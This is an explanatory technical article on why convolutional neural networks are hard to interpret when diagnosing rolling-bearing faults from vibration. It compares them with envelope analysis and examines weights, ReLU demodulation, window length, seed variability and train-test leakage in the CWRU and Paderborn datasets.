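# Why convolutional neural networks are hard to interpret in high-reliability vibration-based fault diagnosis

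## What does a convolutional neural network do when it diagnoses a machine from its vibration?

In vibration-based fault diagnosis, engineers judge the condition of a rotating machine from how its casing shakes. They use it on electric motors, trains, wind turbines and helicopters, because a pitted bearing or a broken gear tooth changes the vibration while the machine is still running. Analysts have long done this work with signal-processing tools, and over the past ten years researchers have also trained neural networks to do it, including convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides many small learned filters along its input, layer after layer, and turns the result into a score for each class of fault. These networks are very accurate on public test recordings, but nobody can readily say what a given network bases its decisions on.

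A useful comparison for a CNN is an older kind of diagnosis whose reason an engineer can write down and check. The standard example is fault diagnosis in rolling bearings.

### A damaged bearing and what the sensor records

A rolling bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that sits still in the housing, and between them a row of balls or rollers, with a cage to keep them apart. Suppose that a small pit forms in the track of the outer ring (the outer race). Every ball that rolls over the pit strikes its edge, and since the balls arrive at even intervals, so do the blows. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, write them as a train of impulses,

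$$i(t)=\sum_k a(t)\,\delta(t-kT),$$

where $T$ is the time between blows, $\delta$ stands for a single instantaneous blow, and $a(t)$ is its strength, which depends on the size of the pit and on how the load spreads over the balls.

Each blow sets the surrounding metal ringing at its resonance frequencies, often thousands of hertz, and the ringing then dies away. The response to one blow is roughly $h(t)=e^{-t/\tau}\cos(2\pi f_{res}t)$, where $f_{res}$ is the resonance frequency. The vibration due to the fault is the convolution of $h$ with the series of blows $i$, $x_{fault}=h*i$, so a new copy of $h$ starts at every blow. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2015), in *Fault diagnosis of rolling element bearings with a spectrum searching method*, simulate a bearing with 110 blows a second, a resonance at 3,900 Hz and a decay rate of 900 per second. The ringing loses nearly two thirds of its amplitude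 in 1.1 milliseconds, and the blows are 9.1 milliseconds apart, so the fault signal is a series of short bursts with quiet between them.

An accelerometer on the casing records these bursts mixed with vibration from the shaft, the gears and the other bearings, as well as random noise, all of it altered by the metal it has travelled through. A machine can have many sources of vibration. In *Signal Processing for the Condition-Based Maintenance of Rotating Machines via Vibration Analysis*, Matania, Bachar and colleagues (2024) count more than 100 monitored parts in a Black Hawk helicopter, over 50 of them bearings. The vibration signal is a list of acceleration readings taken at a fixed rate. The field's benchmark recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) come from a test rig, an electric motor with deliberately damaged bearings. The university's *Apparatus & Procedures* gives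 their rate as 12,000 readings a second, and 48,000 for some recordings.

### The rate of the blows

The useful fact about a bearing is that one can calculate the rate of the blows before looking at any recording. The cage carries the balls round more slowly than the shaft turns. Let $f_r$ be the shaft speed in turns per second, $n$ the number of balls, $d$ their diameter, $D$ the pitch diameter (that of the circle through the centres of the balls) and $\alpha$ the contact angle, the tilt of the line along which a ball presses on the rings. The cage then turns at

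$$f_c=\frac{f_r}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right).$$

Each ball meets a pit in the fixed outer ring once per turn of the cage, so $n$ balls strike it $n f_c$ times a second. A pit in the inner ring travels with the shaft and overtakes the balls at the difference between shaft speed and cage speed, which gives $n(f_r-f_c)$ blows a second. Written out, these are the two main characteristic fault frequencies, the ball-pass frequency of the outer race (BPFO) and that of the inner race (BPFI):

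$$\text{BPFO}=\frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right),\qquad \text{BPFI}=\frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1+\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right).$$

The drive-end bearing of the CWRU rig has nine balls. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *An Optimal Resonant Frequency Band Feature Extraction Method*, work with diameters of 7.938 mm and 39 mm and a contact angle of zero, so the ratio $d/D$ is about 0.203. At 1,797 revolutions per minute the shaft makes 29.95 turns a second, and the formulas give

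$$\text{BPFO}\approx 4.5\times 29.95\times 0.797\approx 107\ \text{Hz},\qquad \text{BPFI}\approx 4.5\times 29.95\times 1.203\approx 162\ \text{Hz}.$$

Feng and colleagues calculate 107.36 Hz for the outer race, although their paper swaps the labels of the two diameters and lists one ball instead of nine. Such errors are easy to catch because the geometry allows a second check. Li and colleagues give the fault frequencies of this bearing as 3.585 and 5.415 times the shaft speed, and *From Noise to Prognosis* (2026) uses the same multiples. By the formulas, the two multiples add up to the number of balls, which gives 9.000, and their difference divided by that number equals the diameter ratio, which gives 0.203.

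For a given bearing, each fault frequency is a fixed multiple of the shaft speed. Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center* records that the motor slows to 1,720 revolutions per minute at its highest load, which lowers every fault frequency by about four percent. A damaged ball has its own fault frequency because it spins 2.357 times per turn of the shaft and the damaged spot strikes both rings in each spin.

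| Place of the damage | Blows per turn of the shaft | At 1,797 rpm | At 1,720 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer race | 3.585 | 107.4 Hz | 102.8 Hz |
| Ball | 4.714 | 141.2 Hz | 135.1 Hz |
| Inner race | 5.415 | 162.2 Hz | 155.2 Hz |

### Envelope analysis

The spectrum of the recording, which gives its strength at each frequency, usually shows no clear peak at 107 Hz. The blows put most of their energy where the structure resonates, thousands of hertz higher, and the shaft and gears dominate the low end of the spectrum. The balls also slip a little, so the blows are not perfectly regular. Li and colleagues imitate this by shifting each simulated burst at random by up to eight samples, which smears out the peaks in the spectrum.

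Analysts therefore use envelope analysis, which *Improved Order Tracking in Vibration Data Utilizing Variable Frequency Drive Signature* describes as the standard approach to bearings. It begins with a band-pass filter, which keeps only a band of frequencies around a resonance. Choosing the band takes some judgement. *Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery Using Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, a study of a different rig, keeps 300 to 2,000 Hz. The shaft there turns at up to about 60 times a second, and imbalance and misalignment show up to about the fourth multiple of that speed, 240 Hz, so a lower limit of 300 Hz should remove them. For a CWRU outer-race recording, Feng and colleagues chose the band using spectral kurtosis, a statistic that is high where a band contains sharp bursts. The resulting band was 2,000 Hz wide around 3,000 Hz.

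Next the analyst extracts the envelope, the slow rise and fall in the strength of the filtered signal. The usual tool is the Hilbert transform, which shifts every frequency component by a quarter of a cycle. Take a fast oscillation at $f_z$ whose strength varies slowly at $f_n$:

$$x(t)=\left[1+A\cos(2\pi f_n t)\right]\sin(2\pi f_z t).$$

Squaring the signal and its shifted copy, adding the squares and taking the square root removes the fast oscillation and leaves $|1+A\cos(2\pi f_n t)|$. In a bearing, $f_z$ is the resonance frequency, which depends on the housing and carries little information about the fault, and $f_n$ is the rate of the impacts.

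The last step is to compute the spectrum of this envelope. If the outer race has a pit, the spectrum has peaks at 107 Hz and its whole multiples. Feng and colleagues found the fault frequency and its second to fifth multiples in the CWRU recording. They used 2,048 readings, about 0.17 seconds, which can separate frequencies roughly 6 Hz apart, enough to tell 107 Hz from 162 Hz. A pit in the inner race passes in and out of the loaded side of the bearing once per turn, so the impacts strengthen and weaken at the shaft speed, and smaller peaks appear on either side of the main one, separated from it by the shaft frequency. *Pattern Recognition of Bearing Faults using Smoother Statistical Features* (2015) shows this pattern on another test machine.

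A healthy bearing can also produce a peak at a fault frequency. According to *An Overview of Bearing Vibration Analysis*, a guide from the bearing manufacturer Schaeffler, balls passing under load produce some vibration at the ball-pass rate even without a fault, typically at 100 Hz for a shaft speed of 1,800 revolutions per minute, and this vibration grows with the clearance in the bearing. Matania and colleagues therefore compare the strength at each fault frequency with earlier recordings from the healthy machine, and raise an alarm only when it crosses a threshold. Each fault frequency has its own indicator, so the alarm identifies the damaged part.

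An engineer who reports an outer-race fault in this way can explain in one sentence that the envelope of the 2 to 4 kHz band has peaks at 107 Hz and its multiples, well above the healthy level, and that outer-race damage in this bearing at this speed must appear at 107 Hz. A colleague can dispute any part of this by measuring the shaft speed again, looking up the bearing or trying another filter band.

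The method can still fail. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, with heavy noise and a resonance at 900 Hz, spectral kurtosis selected a band around 4,250 Hz, and the envelope spectrum showed no trace of the fault. Li and colleagues found no evident fault frequency when they applied envelope analysis to a recording from early in the failure of a real bearing, but their own search for families of multiples found 230.4 Hz. Feng and colleagues calculate 236.4 Hz for the same bearing, so an analyst also has to allow some tolerance. In the simulated case, though, anyone can see that the method failed because the filter was in the wrong place.

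### The same recording in a CNN

Envelope analysis requires knowledge of resonances and ball counts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) write in *TFN* that neural networks are attractive because they learn features from the data, while older methods demand too much expertise for wide industrial use. CNNs come from image recognition, and researchers at first converted vibration signals into images to use them. A one-dimensional CNN takes the signal directly as input.

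The first step is to cut the long recording into windows. Decker and colleagues cut CWRU recordings, made at 48,000 readings a second, into non-overlapping windows of 3,000 readings and scale the values to lie between −1 and 1. Each window lasts 62.5 milliseconds. At 1,797 revolutions per minute, that is a little less than two turns of the shaft, with six or seven impacts if the outer race is damaged. Each window is labelled as healthy, inner-race damage or outer-race damage, and counts as one example.

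The window then enters a convolutional layer, which contains a set of kernels, the learned filters. A kernel is a short list of weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$. At every position $t$ the layer multiplies the weights by the readings beneath them, adds the products and adds a constant $b$:

$$h(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,x(t+j)+b.$$

The output is large where the signal locally resembles the kernel. For example, a kernel whose 64 weights oscillate with a period of 16 readings responds to ringing near 3,000 Hz and hardly at all to slow shaft vibration. Every kernel therefore has a frequency response, like the analyst's band-pass filter, which describes how strongly it passes each frequency. The layer applies all its kernels in parallel, and each produces a filtered copy of the window, called a channel.

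Three simple operations usually follow. Batch normalization rescales each channel to a common mean and spread, which makes training faster and more stable. The activation function, commonly ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Pooling shortens each channel, for example by keeping only the larger of every two neighbouring values.

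Together, these operations come close to the first two steps of envelope analysis. A kernel tuned to the resonance filters the signal, ReLU cuts off the lower half of the oscillation, and repeated pooling keeps the local peaks, which follow the envelope. A CNN could therefore carry out something like envelope analysis, but its architecture doesn't guarantee this, because the weights start out random and training may change them in any way that improves the scores.

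The network repeats the block several times, and each block works on the output of the one before, so later values depend on longer stretches of the original signal. The length of these stretches matters for bearings because the evidence lies in the spacing of the blows. At 48,000 readings a second, two successive outer-race blows are about 447 readings apart. With kernels of three weights and pooling that halves the length after every layer, a single value spans that interval only after eight convolutional layers. A shallower network of this kind can compare one blow with the next only in its dense layers.

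Dense layers (also called fully connected layers) take all the remaining values from all channels, form weighted sums of them, and end with one number per class. The softmax function turns these numbers $s_i$ into positive scores that add up to one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If the last layer gives 4 for outer race, 1 for inner race and 0 for healthy, the scores are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the diagnosis is outer-race damage. The scores add up to one whatever the input. A window from a machine with a cracked gear, a fault not on the list, would still receive scores for only these three classes, and one of them might well be high.

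Training sets the weights. For each labelled window the computer calculates a loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the score of the correct class. In the example the loss is about 0.07 if the outer race has the pit, and about 3.07 if the inner race has it. Backpropagation then calculates whether a small increase in each weight, in every layer, would raise or lower the loss, and the computer adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Decker and colleagues go through their training windows 50 times in this way. The network learns only from the windows and their labels, and nobody enters the shaft speed, the number of balls or the formula for the ball-pass frequency.

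### What it means to interpret such a network

Qian Chen's doctoral thesis, *Research on Interpretability of Deep Learning for Intelligent Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery* (2025), describes the rationale, logic and scope of these models' diagnoses as unclear. This gives a working definition of interpretability as the degree to which a person can tell what evidence a model used, how it combined that evidence into a decision, and where it stops being valid.

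In envelope analysis, the evidence is the strength of the envelope at a few frequencies, and the logic is a comparison with the calculated fault frequencies and with the healthy machine. The method stops being valid when the shaft speed or geometry used in the calculation is wrong, when the filter misses the resonance, or when the damage produces no regular impacts. With a trained CNN, one can print every weight and repeat every multiplication and still not know what evidence it uses, what logic it applies, or when it stops being valid.

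Researchers have tried to answer this question in two ways. One is post-hoc explanation, which explains a model's decision after training without changing the model. An attribution, for example, scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and the scores are often drawn as a heat map over the signal. The network keeps its accuracy, and the method works on networks already in use. Chen thinks that, for vibration, the results are hard to read and take a lot of computation.

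A model is interpretable by design when all or part of its structure has a known physical meaning from the start. For example, the first layer of Chen and colleagues' Time-Frequency Network contains only filters of a prescribed mathematical form, so after training one can read off which frequencies those filters pass. The explanation is part of the network's own calculation rather than a second calculation about it. According to Chen, this constraint can make the network harder to extend and sometimes less accurate. The first layer may also feed a dozen layers that have no known physical meaning.

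### The complaint

The field's complaint about CNNs, as Chen and colleagues put it in *TFN*, is that it is difficult to find the logical basis on which they extract features and classify. This makes their results less credible and limits their use where diagnosis has to be highly reliable, as in aero-engines. The thesis describes the practical consequences. Maintenance staff who do not trust a network will run another diagnostic method alongside it, at extra cost. Developers who cannot trace the cause of a wrong diagnosis do not know what to fix. Machines in service also meet conditions that no laboratory reproduced, and nobody can vouch for the network under those conditions.

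Both works give this as their reason for building interpretable networks, and it is more a premise of their research than a result. Matania and colleagues write that machine-learning methods are valuable for classifying faults when there are enough recordings of faults, but less relevant where such recordings are rare. Fault recordings are likely to be rare for machines whose operators replace parts before they fail. Chen grants that scarce fault data and poor transfer to new conditions also hold these networks back, but argues that research has partly eased both problems and that interpretability is now the critical bottleneck. If Matania and colleagues are right, though, even a fully transparent CNN would have too few examples to learn from.

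## Why can the reason for a diagnosis not be read from the trained network?

Even if a manufacturer published the weights of a trained CNN, they would not show an engineer why the network diagnosed outer-race damage. It is hard to translate the weights into an explanation like the analyst's about peaks at 107 Hz.

### Counting the weights

Chen and colleagues put their interpretable first layer in front of an ordinary CNN, which they call the backbone and also train on its own. The backbone is a small network that takes windows of 1,024 readings and, for the CWRU data, chooses among ten classes: a healthy bearing, and three sizes of damage in each of three places. Their description of its layers is enough to count its weights.

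| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 16 kernels × 15 readings | 240 |
| Second convolution | 32 kernels × 3 steps × 16 channels | 1,536 |
| Third convolution | 64 kernels × 3 steps × 32 channels | 6,144 |
| Fourth convolution | 128 kernels × 3 steps × 64 channels | 24,576 |
| First dense layer | 512 inputs × 256 outputs | 131,072 |
| Second dense layer | 256 inputs × 64 outputs | 16,384 |
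| Last dense layer | 64 inputs × 10 classes | 640 |
| Total | | 180,592 |

The biases and batch normalization add another 1,050 parameters. The first layer, the only one that works directly on the vibration signal, has one in 750 of the weights, while the first dense layer has nearly three quarters of them. In *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues trained two CNNs on the same recordings, one with 69,644 parameters and the other with 6,463,180. The larger one was on average only three percentage points more accurate.

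A trained network is hard to read because nobody chose what each weight should do. Size alone would not make it unreadable, since even a long computer program can be read when its author wrote each line for a purpose. A weight's position in the file doesn't show what it does either. Swapping two kernels in the first layer, along with the matching weights in the second, leaves the network's scores exactly the same for every input. The 16 kernels of the first layer alone can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways.

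The weights that matter also depend on the window, because wherever ReLU outputs a zero, the weights that multiply it have no effect. In the backbone, ReLU either passes or blocks a value at about 145,000 points for each window. For one fixed pattern of passing and blocking, and of choices in the pooling, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of the 1,024 readings per class, whose weights an engineer could plot and study. The next window changes the pattern and therefore the sums. So an engineer can work out how the network treated one window and still not know how it will treat another.

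### A kernel as a filter

The first layer is the easiest part to understand, because signal processing already has a theory of it. Engineers call a weighted sum that slides along a signal a finite impulse response filter, and a convolutional layer calculates exactly that. When a pure oscillation of frequency $f$ enters a kernel, an oscillation of the same frequency comes out, stronger or weaker by the factor

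$$H(f)=\left|\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,e^{-2\pi i f j/f_s}\right|,$$

where $m$ is the number of weights and $f_s$ the number of readings per second. This is the kernel's frequency response, the strength of the Fourier transform of its weights. A kernel with the two weights 1 and 1 adds neighbouring readings, and the formula gives $2|\cos(\pi f/f_s)|$. It doubles slow oscillations and removes the fastest one the recording can contain, at half the sampling rate. With the weights 1 and −1 the formula gives $2|\sin(\pi f/f_s)|$, and the kernel does the opposite.

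The first-layer kernels in the backbone are too short to be tuned to a characteristic fault frequency, however the network is trained. Each has 15 weights, which cover 0.31 milliseconds at 48,000 readings a second, so it can hardly separate frequencies less than about 3,200 Hz apart. Covering a single period of a 107 Hz signal would take 447 weights.

Chen and colleagues plotted the responses of an ordinary layer with random starting weights and found them scattered, with no identifiable pass band (the range of frequencies that a filter lets through). They then trained networks on CWRU recordings with 12,000 readings a second, averaged the response over all the kernels of the first layer, and compared it with the four bands in which the recordings have most of their energy. In the ordinary networks, the average rose in only one of the four. Chen and colleagues conclude that these networks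 extract too little of the information. The plot does not support so strong a conclusion, because the bands with the most energy need not be the ones that separate the faults, and an average shows little about single kernels. It does support the weaker claim that an engineer cannot learn from the plot what the network relies on.

A network may also not need clear pass bands. *DC is all you need* (Kechris, Dan and colleagues, 2024) works out what ReLU does to the frequencies in a signal. If an oscillation of strength 1 and frequency $f$ passes through a kernel and then through ReLU, the output's average over time is $H(f)/\pi$, where $H(f)$ is the kernel's response at that frequency. Two tones therefore give different averages if the kernel responds to them even slightly differently. In the paper's demonstration, the averages from a single untrained kernel with two random weights separated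 tones around 3, 5 and 10 Hz. Machine vibration is much messier than single tones, but if a gentle slope in a random response is enough to tell signals apart, training need not turn it into something an engineer would recognise as a filter.

### How 107 Hz can appear inside the network

One might hope to read the network layer by layer, with a frequency response for each kernel. This works for the first layer and fails after the first ReLU. The outer-race fault is a good example. Take ringing at 3,000 Hz whose strength rises and falls 107 times a second:

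$$x(t)=\left[1+A\cos(2\pi\cdot 107\,t)\right]\cos(2\pi\cdot 3000\,t),\qquad 0<A\le 1.$$

Multiplying this out gives the sum of three tones, at 2,893, 3,000 and 3,107 Hz. The signal contains nothing at 107 Hz, so no filter can extract that frequency from it.

ReLU keeps the positive half of every cycle. The bracket is never negative, so it multiplies a 3,000 Hz wave with its lower half cut off. Such a wave has an average of $1/\pi$ plus components at 3,000 Hz and above, which gives

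$$\max(0,x(t))=\frac{1}{\pi}+\frac{A}{\pi}\cos(2\pi\cdot 107\,t)+\text{terms near 3,000 Hz and above}.$$

The signal now has a component at 107 Hz, with nearly a third of the strength of the original modulation. Pooling then removes the fast terms. At 48,000 readings a second, one cycle of the ringing lasts 16 readings, so averaging over 16 readings cancels the ringing and leaves the slow part almost unchanged. A simple AM radio recovers speech from a carrier wave in the same way, with a rectifier and a low-pass filter. Max pooling over the same 16 readings follows the envelope directly. The pooled channel has 3,000 values a second, so a later kernel with 28 weights can cover a full period of 107 Hz.

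Kechris and colleagues show that this is a general property of ReLU, which adds a constant, multiples of the input frequencies, and their sums and differences (here, 3,107 minus 3,000). In a trained CNN that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor, they found that the first three ReLU layers added multiples of the heart rate and the pooling layer after them removed the higher ones.

A later kernel thus works on frequencies that the network has partly created, so its frequency response no longer shows which of the machine's frequencies it detects. Pooling makes this worse. If a recording has 12,000 readings a second and the network pools by two, the pooled channel has 6,000 values a second and can represent nothing above 3,000 Hz. A component at 3,500 Hz then appears at 2,500 Hz, unless a kernel has already removed it. A second-layer kernel that responds at 2,500 Hz may therefore be responding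 to a component that was originally at either frequency. The kernel also sums 16 channels, each with its own filter and its own blocked values.

Two networks could have the same first layer, with the same broad response around 3,000 Hz, but differ in their later layers. In one network, the later layers might measure how often the ringing recurs, which is close to envelope analysis. In the other, they might measure only how strong the ringing is, so the network would raise a false alarm if anything other than a fault made the housing ring.

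### What a short window leaves out

The architecture does allow some conclusions without examining the weights, because a network cannot use evidence that its input does not contain. Chen and colleagues cut the CWRU recordings into windows of 1,024 readings. At 48,000 readings a second, each window lasts 21 milliseconds, but the shaft takes 33 milliseconds to turn once at 1,797 revolutions per minute. As a rule of thumb, two frequencies appear as separate peaks in a spectrum only if they differ by at least one divided by the window length.

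| Window | Duration | Turns of the shaft | Outer-race blows | Smallest separable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 readings at 48,000 per second | 21.3 ms | 0.64 | 2.3 | 47 Hz |
| 3,000 readings at 48,000 per second | 62.5 ms | 1.9 | 6.7 | 16 Hz |
| 1,024 readings at 12,000 per second | 85.3 ms | 2.6 | 9.2 | 12 Hz |

An analyst who suspects inner-race damage looks for side peaks 30 Hz from the main one, but in the 21-millisecond window these merge with the main peak. The blow rates of a damaged ball and a damaged outer race, which are 34 Hz apart, also merge. The window may catch an inner-race pit mostly inside the loaded zone or mostly outside it, so two windows from the same bearing can look quite different. At 12,000 readings a second, a window of 1,024 readings lasts 85 milliseconds instead of 21 and can show all of these differences. In *Convolutional Neural Network with Attention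 Mechanism and Visual Vibration Signal Analysis*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) likewise chose analysis frames long enough to contain at least one full rotation.

The network can lose information before the decision even when the window is long enough to contain it. In Chen and colleagues' backbone, a value in the fourth convolutional layer depends on only 26 readings of the signal, about half a millisecond at the higher sampling rate. The last pooling step then reduces each channel to four values, one for each quarter of the window. Four values in 21 milliseconds can represent oscillations up to 94 Hz, so 107 Hz is too fast. With the longer window, the limit drops to 23 Hz. The dense layers might still infer the blow rate indirectly, for instance from how many quarters contain a burst, but this network cannot calculate anything like an envelope spectrum. The backbone nevertheless reached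 97.8 percent accuracy on a five-class gearbox test with added noise, probably by using something other than what an analyst would look for.

### Attempts to read the inside

Researchers have tried to find out what the later layers respond to. *Interpretability of deep convolutional neural networks on rolling bearing fault diagnosis* (Yang, Li and Zhang, 2021), an early attempt on bearings, applied activation maximization and saliency maps to two datasets. Activation maximization keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the input. It starts from an arbitrary signal, calculates how each reading affects the output of one chosen unit, and adjusts the signal step by step until that output is as large as possible. The final signal shows what the unit responds to most. The paper reports that the results agree with established diagnostic knowledge. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues,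 the first convolutional layers pick out signal peaks, and the fully connected layer responds to more complex sequences.

This is plausible, but it would be true of almost any network trained on impulsive signals. The method gives one preferred input per unit, which may not resemble any vibration a machine could produce. A unit may also respond nearly as strongly to quite different signals. Most importantly, an engineer would need a blow rate in hertz to check the diagnosis, and "sequences" is much vaguer than that.

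A more recent line of work starts from signal processing. *A feature extraction interpretability research of one-dimensional convolutional neural networks* (2026) relates these networks to classical spectral analysis: kernels act as filters, and each successive layer covers a narrower frequency band in finer detail. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had presented the same idea, with experiments, in *Study on the Interpretability of One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks*. They compare the stacked layers to the zoom Fourier transform, which filters out a band and keeps fewer samples, and so separates frequencies more finely. Their networks have a single kernel of 20 weights in each layer and use max pooling in place of ReLU. On their test rig, which records 25,600 readings a second, the first pooling step shortens the signal by a factor of 20. A 20-weight kernel in the next layer then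 covers 16 milliseconds, about one period of the 61 Hz fault frequency.

They trained these networks to distinguish healthy bearings from those with outer-race damage and plotted the spectrum of the signal in each layer. For the damaged bearing on their rig, peaks appeared at 59 Hz and its multiples. For the CWRU bearing, a peak appeared at about 108 Hz, close to the theoretical 107.36 Hz. These are the clearest signs of a characteristic fault frequency inside a CNN, and they confirm that the rectifier mechanism works on real recordings, but they do not show that the network bases its decision on the peak. Max pooling would bring out the blow rate in almost any clear outer-race recording, whatever the weights. Wang and colleagues also note that the two conditions differ plainly in amplitude after the first few layers, so a network could separate them by signal strength alone.

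Wang and colleagues' experiment on depth strengthens this doubt. Networks with four and five blocks of convolution and pooling reached 100 percent accuracy on the test rig, but one with six blocks reached only 93.86 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the six-block network's last output, which covers only 0 to 20 Hz and so loses the 61 Hz fault frequency. But the five-block network's last output covers only 0 to 40 Hz, which also excludes the fault frequency, and that network made no errors in the end, although its training was less steady. Either the fault frequency reached the decision in some altered form or the network did not need it. The networks in this experiment are also far simpler than the backbone, with one kernel per layer and two classes instead of 16 to 128 kernels per layer and ten classes.

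*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) analyzes networks of realistic size. It collects the outputs of several layers for every moment in a window, groups moments with similar outputs into "concepts", and calculates which input frequencies would strengthen each concept. The method found the relevant frequency bands that had been planted in artificial signals. In a network trained on CWRU data, most concepts belonged to one class. One concept had a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz at the drive-end sensor, and others had weaker bands around 800 to 1,000 Hz.

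Holzapfel and colleagues present these bands as characteristic fault frequencies, but this bearing's fault frequencies lie between 107 and 162 Hz, and 2,000 Hz looks much more like a resonance. The finding is still useful because it narrows down which part of the spectrum the network uses, but it doesn't show how the network uses it. A band would appear at 2,000 Hz whether the network measures how often bursts at that frequency recur or only how strong they are.

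### Networks trained from different starts

Even if someone fully understood one trained network, another with the same architecture and training data might work differently, because training begins from random weights. Holzapfel and colleagues trained each of their networks from 11 random starts. On artificial data, the random seed (the number that fixes all the random choices) explained 70% of the variance in how well the extracted concepts matched the planted patterns, while the method's main setting explained 2%. Some of the seed's effect may not come from the networks, because the seed also controlled the analysis.

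Studies in other fields show that retraining a network with a different random seed can change the features it learns. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) tested five seeds for the model and five for the explanation method on online-course data. Changing the model's seed greatly altered the importance of the input features, while changing the explanation method's seed had a much smaller effect. *Agree to Disagree* (2021), a study of healthcare data, found that identical networks learn different features when the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random) changes. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, did not vary in this way. In text classification, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that on average 40 to 60 percent of the most important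 units differ between seeds.

The closest evidence for vibration comes from networks with different architectures. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, trained a CNN, a recurrent network and a fully connected network to detect outer-race damage in recordings from Paderborn University. All three detected more than 99 percent of the faults in the training data, which came from artificially damaged bearings. On bearings with real wear damage, the CNN detected 95.6 percent, the recurrent network 81.4 percent and the fully connected network 63.9 percent.

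Attribution scores calculated for the envelope spectrum suggest why. For faults that envelope analysis can also detect, the CNN relied most on the outer-race frequency and its multiples, and the fully connected network relied on them least. For faults without these classic symptoms, all three networks relied largely on something else. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the random start, but it shows that networks that perform almost equally well can use different evidence from the same vibration data, and that this difference matters when the faults change. An operator who retrains a network on new recordings therefore cannot assume that an explanation of the old network still applies, even if accuracy is unchanged.

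## Does high test accuracy show that the network has learned the fault?

Much of the evidence that CNNs can diagnose bearings comes from two public datasets. Each yields thousands of windows from a few dozen bearings at most, so the meaning of a test accuracy depends on how researchers split the windows between training and testing.

### The Case Western Reserve and Paderborn recordings

The CWRU rig consists of a 2-horsepower motor, a torque sensor and a dynamometer that loads the motor. As *Explainable fault and severity classification for rolling element bearings using Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2024) describes, the experimenters made single pits in the bearings by electro-discharge machining, which erodes metal with sparks. The pits were 0.007 to 0.040 inches (0.18 to 1.0 mm) across. Each damaged bearing ran at four motor loads, from zero to 3 horsepower, for about ten seconds per recording.

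Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, count 18 damaged bearings in the part of the data they use, one for each combination of three damage locations, three pit sizes and the two ends of the motor. The healthy data come from a single pair of bearings.

The Paderborn University dataset has 32 bearings. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Rotating Machinery Intelligent Diagnosis* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists six undamaged bearings, twelve that the experimenters damaged with an engraver, a drill or sparks, and fourteen that wore out in accelerated lifetime tests. Of the worn bearings, five have damage to the outer ring, six to the inner ring and three to both. The experimenters recorded each bearing 20 times under each of four combinations of speed, torque and radial force, so each damaged bearing has about 80 recordings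 of the same damage. *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* (Matania, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,493 Paderborn recordings but only 26 distinct faults. For the CWRU dataset, it counts 416 recordings and 12 faults.

### How a random split leaks

A ten-second recording at 12,000 readings a second yields about 117 windows of 1,024 readings. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, which compares several kinds of neural network on seven datasets, cuts recordings into windows of this length and randomly assigns 80 percent of them to training and the rest to testing. Its CWRU task has the same ten classes as the task for Chen and colleagues' backbone: nine kinds of damage and one healthy state, all recorded without load. The split gives 1,051 training windows and 263 test windows.

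Under this procedure, a test window is rarely new to the network, because for about 96 percent of test windows, the window directly before or after is in the training set. Besides the type of fault, windows from one recording share the exact shape of the pit, the fit of the bearing in its housing, the path of the vibration to the sensor, and the speed and background noise during those ten seconds. Matania and colleagues point out that taking a rig apart to change the bearing often alters the rig's vibration in ways unrelated to the fault.

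All the windows of a recording have the same label, so any property they share predicts that label. Training lowers the loss whichever property the network uses, and a wrong choice does not lower test accuracy because the test windows have the same properties. This is data leakage, and a property such as the fit of the bearing is a shortcut.

The benchmark's one-dimensional CNN scored about 99 percent on the CWRU task. But each class was one recording of one bearing, so a network that had only learned to tell the ten recordings apart would have scored just as well. Adding the recordings at other loads would not solve this, because each damage class would still contain only one bearing. Holding that bearing out for testing would leave its class with no training data.

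The benchmark's Paderborn task has thirteen classes, one for each of thirteen bearings. The benchmark's list gives two of these bearings, KA04 and KA22, the same description, a single point of fatigue pitting on the outer ring at the lowest severity. The best networks still scored above 95 percent on the task, which included telling these two apart.

Researchers can keep training and test data apart at several levels, and each level removes some of the common properties.

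| What the split keeps apart | What training and test data still have in common |
|---|---|
| Windows, at random | Recording, mounting, bearing, machine |
| Recordings at different speeds or loads | Bearing and machine, often the mounting |
| Bearings | Machine |
| Machines | Only what the two machines happen to have in common |

### Telling apart bearings with the same fault

Zhao and colleagues tested directly whether networks can recognise an individual bearing, using three pairs from the Paderborn data. KA03 and KA06 have engraved outer-ring damage, KA08 and KA09 have drilled outer-ring damage, and KI07 and KI08 have engraved inner-ring damage, all of the second severity level. The two bearings in each pair had the same type of fault, made with the same kind of tool, and ran under the same condition. The networks had to classify which of the two a window came from, with 200 training and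 50 test windows each.

A network that responded only to the type of fault would classify half of the windows correctly. Zhao and colleagues report the accuracies only in a graph and describe them as high, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

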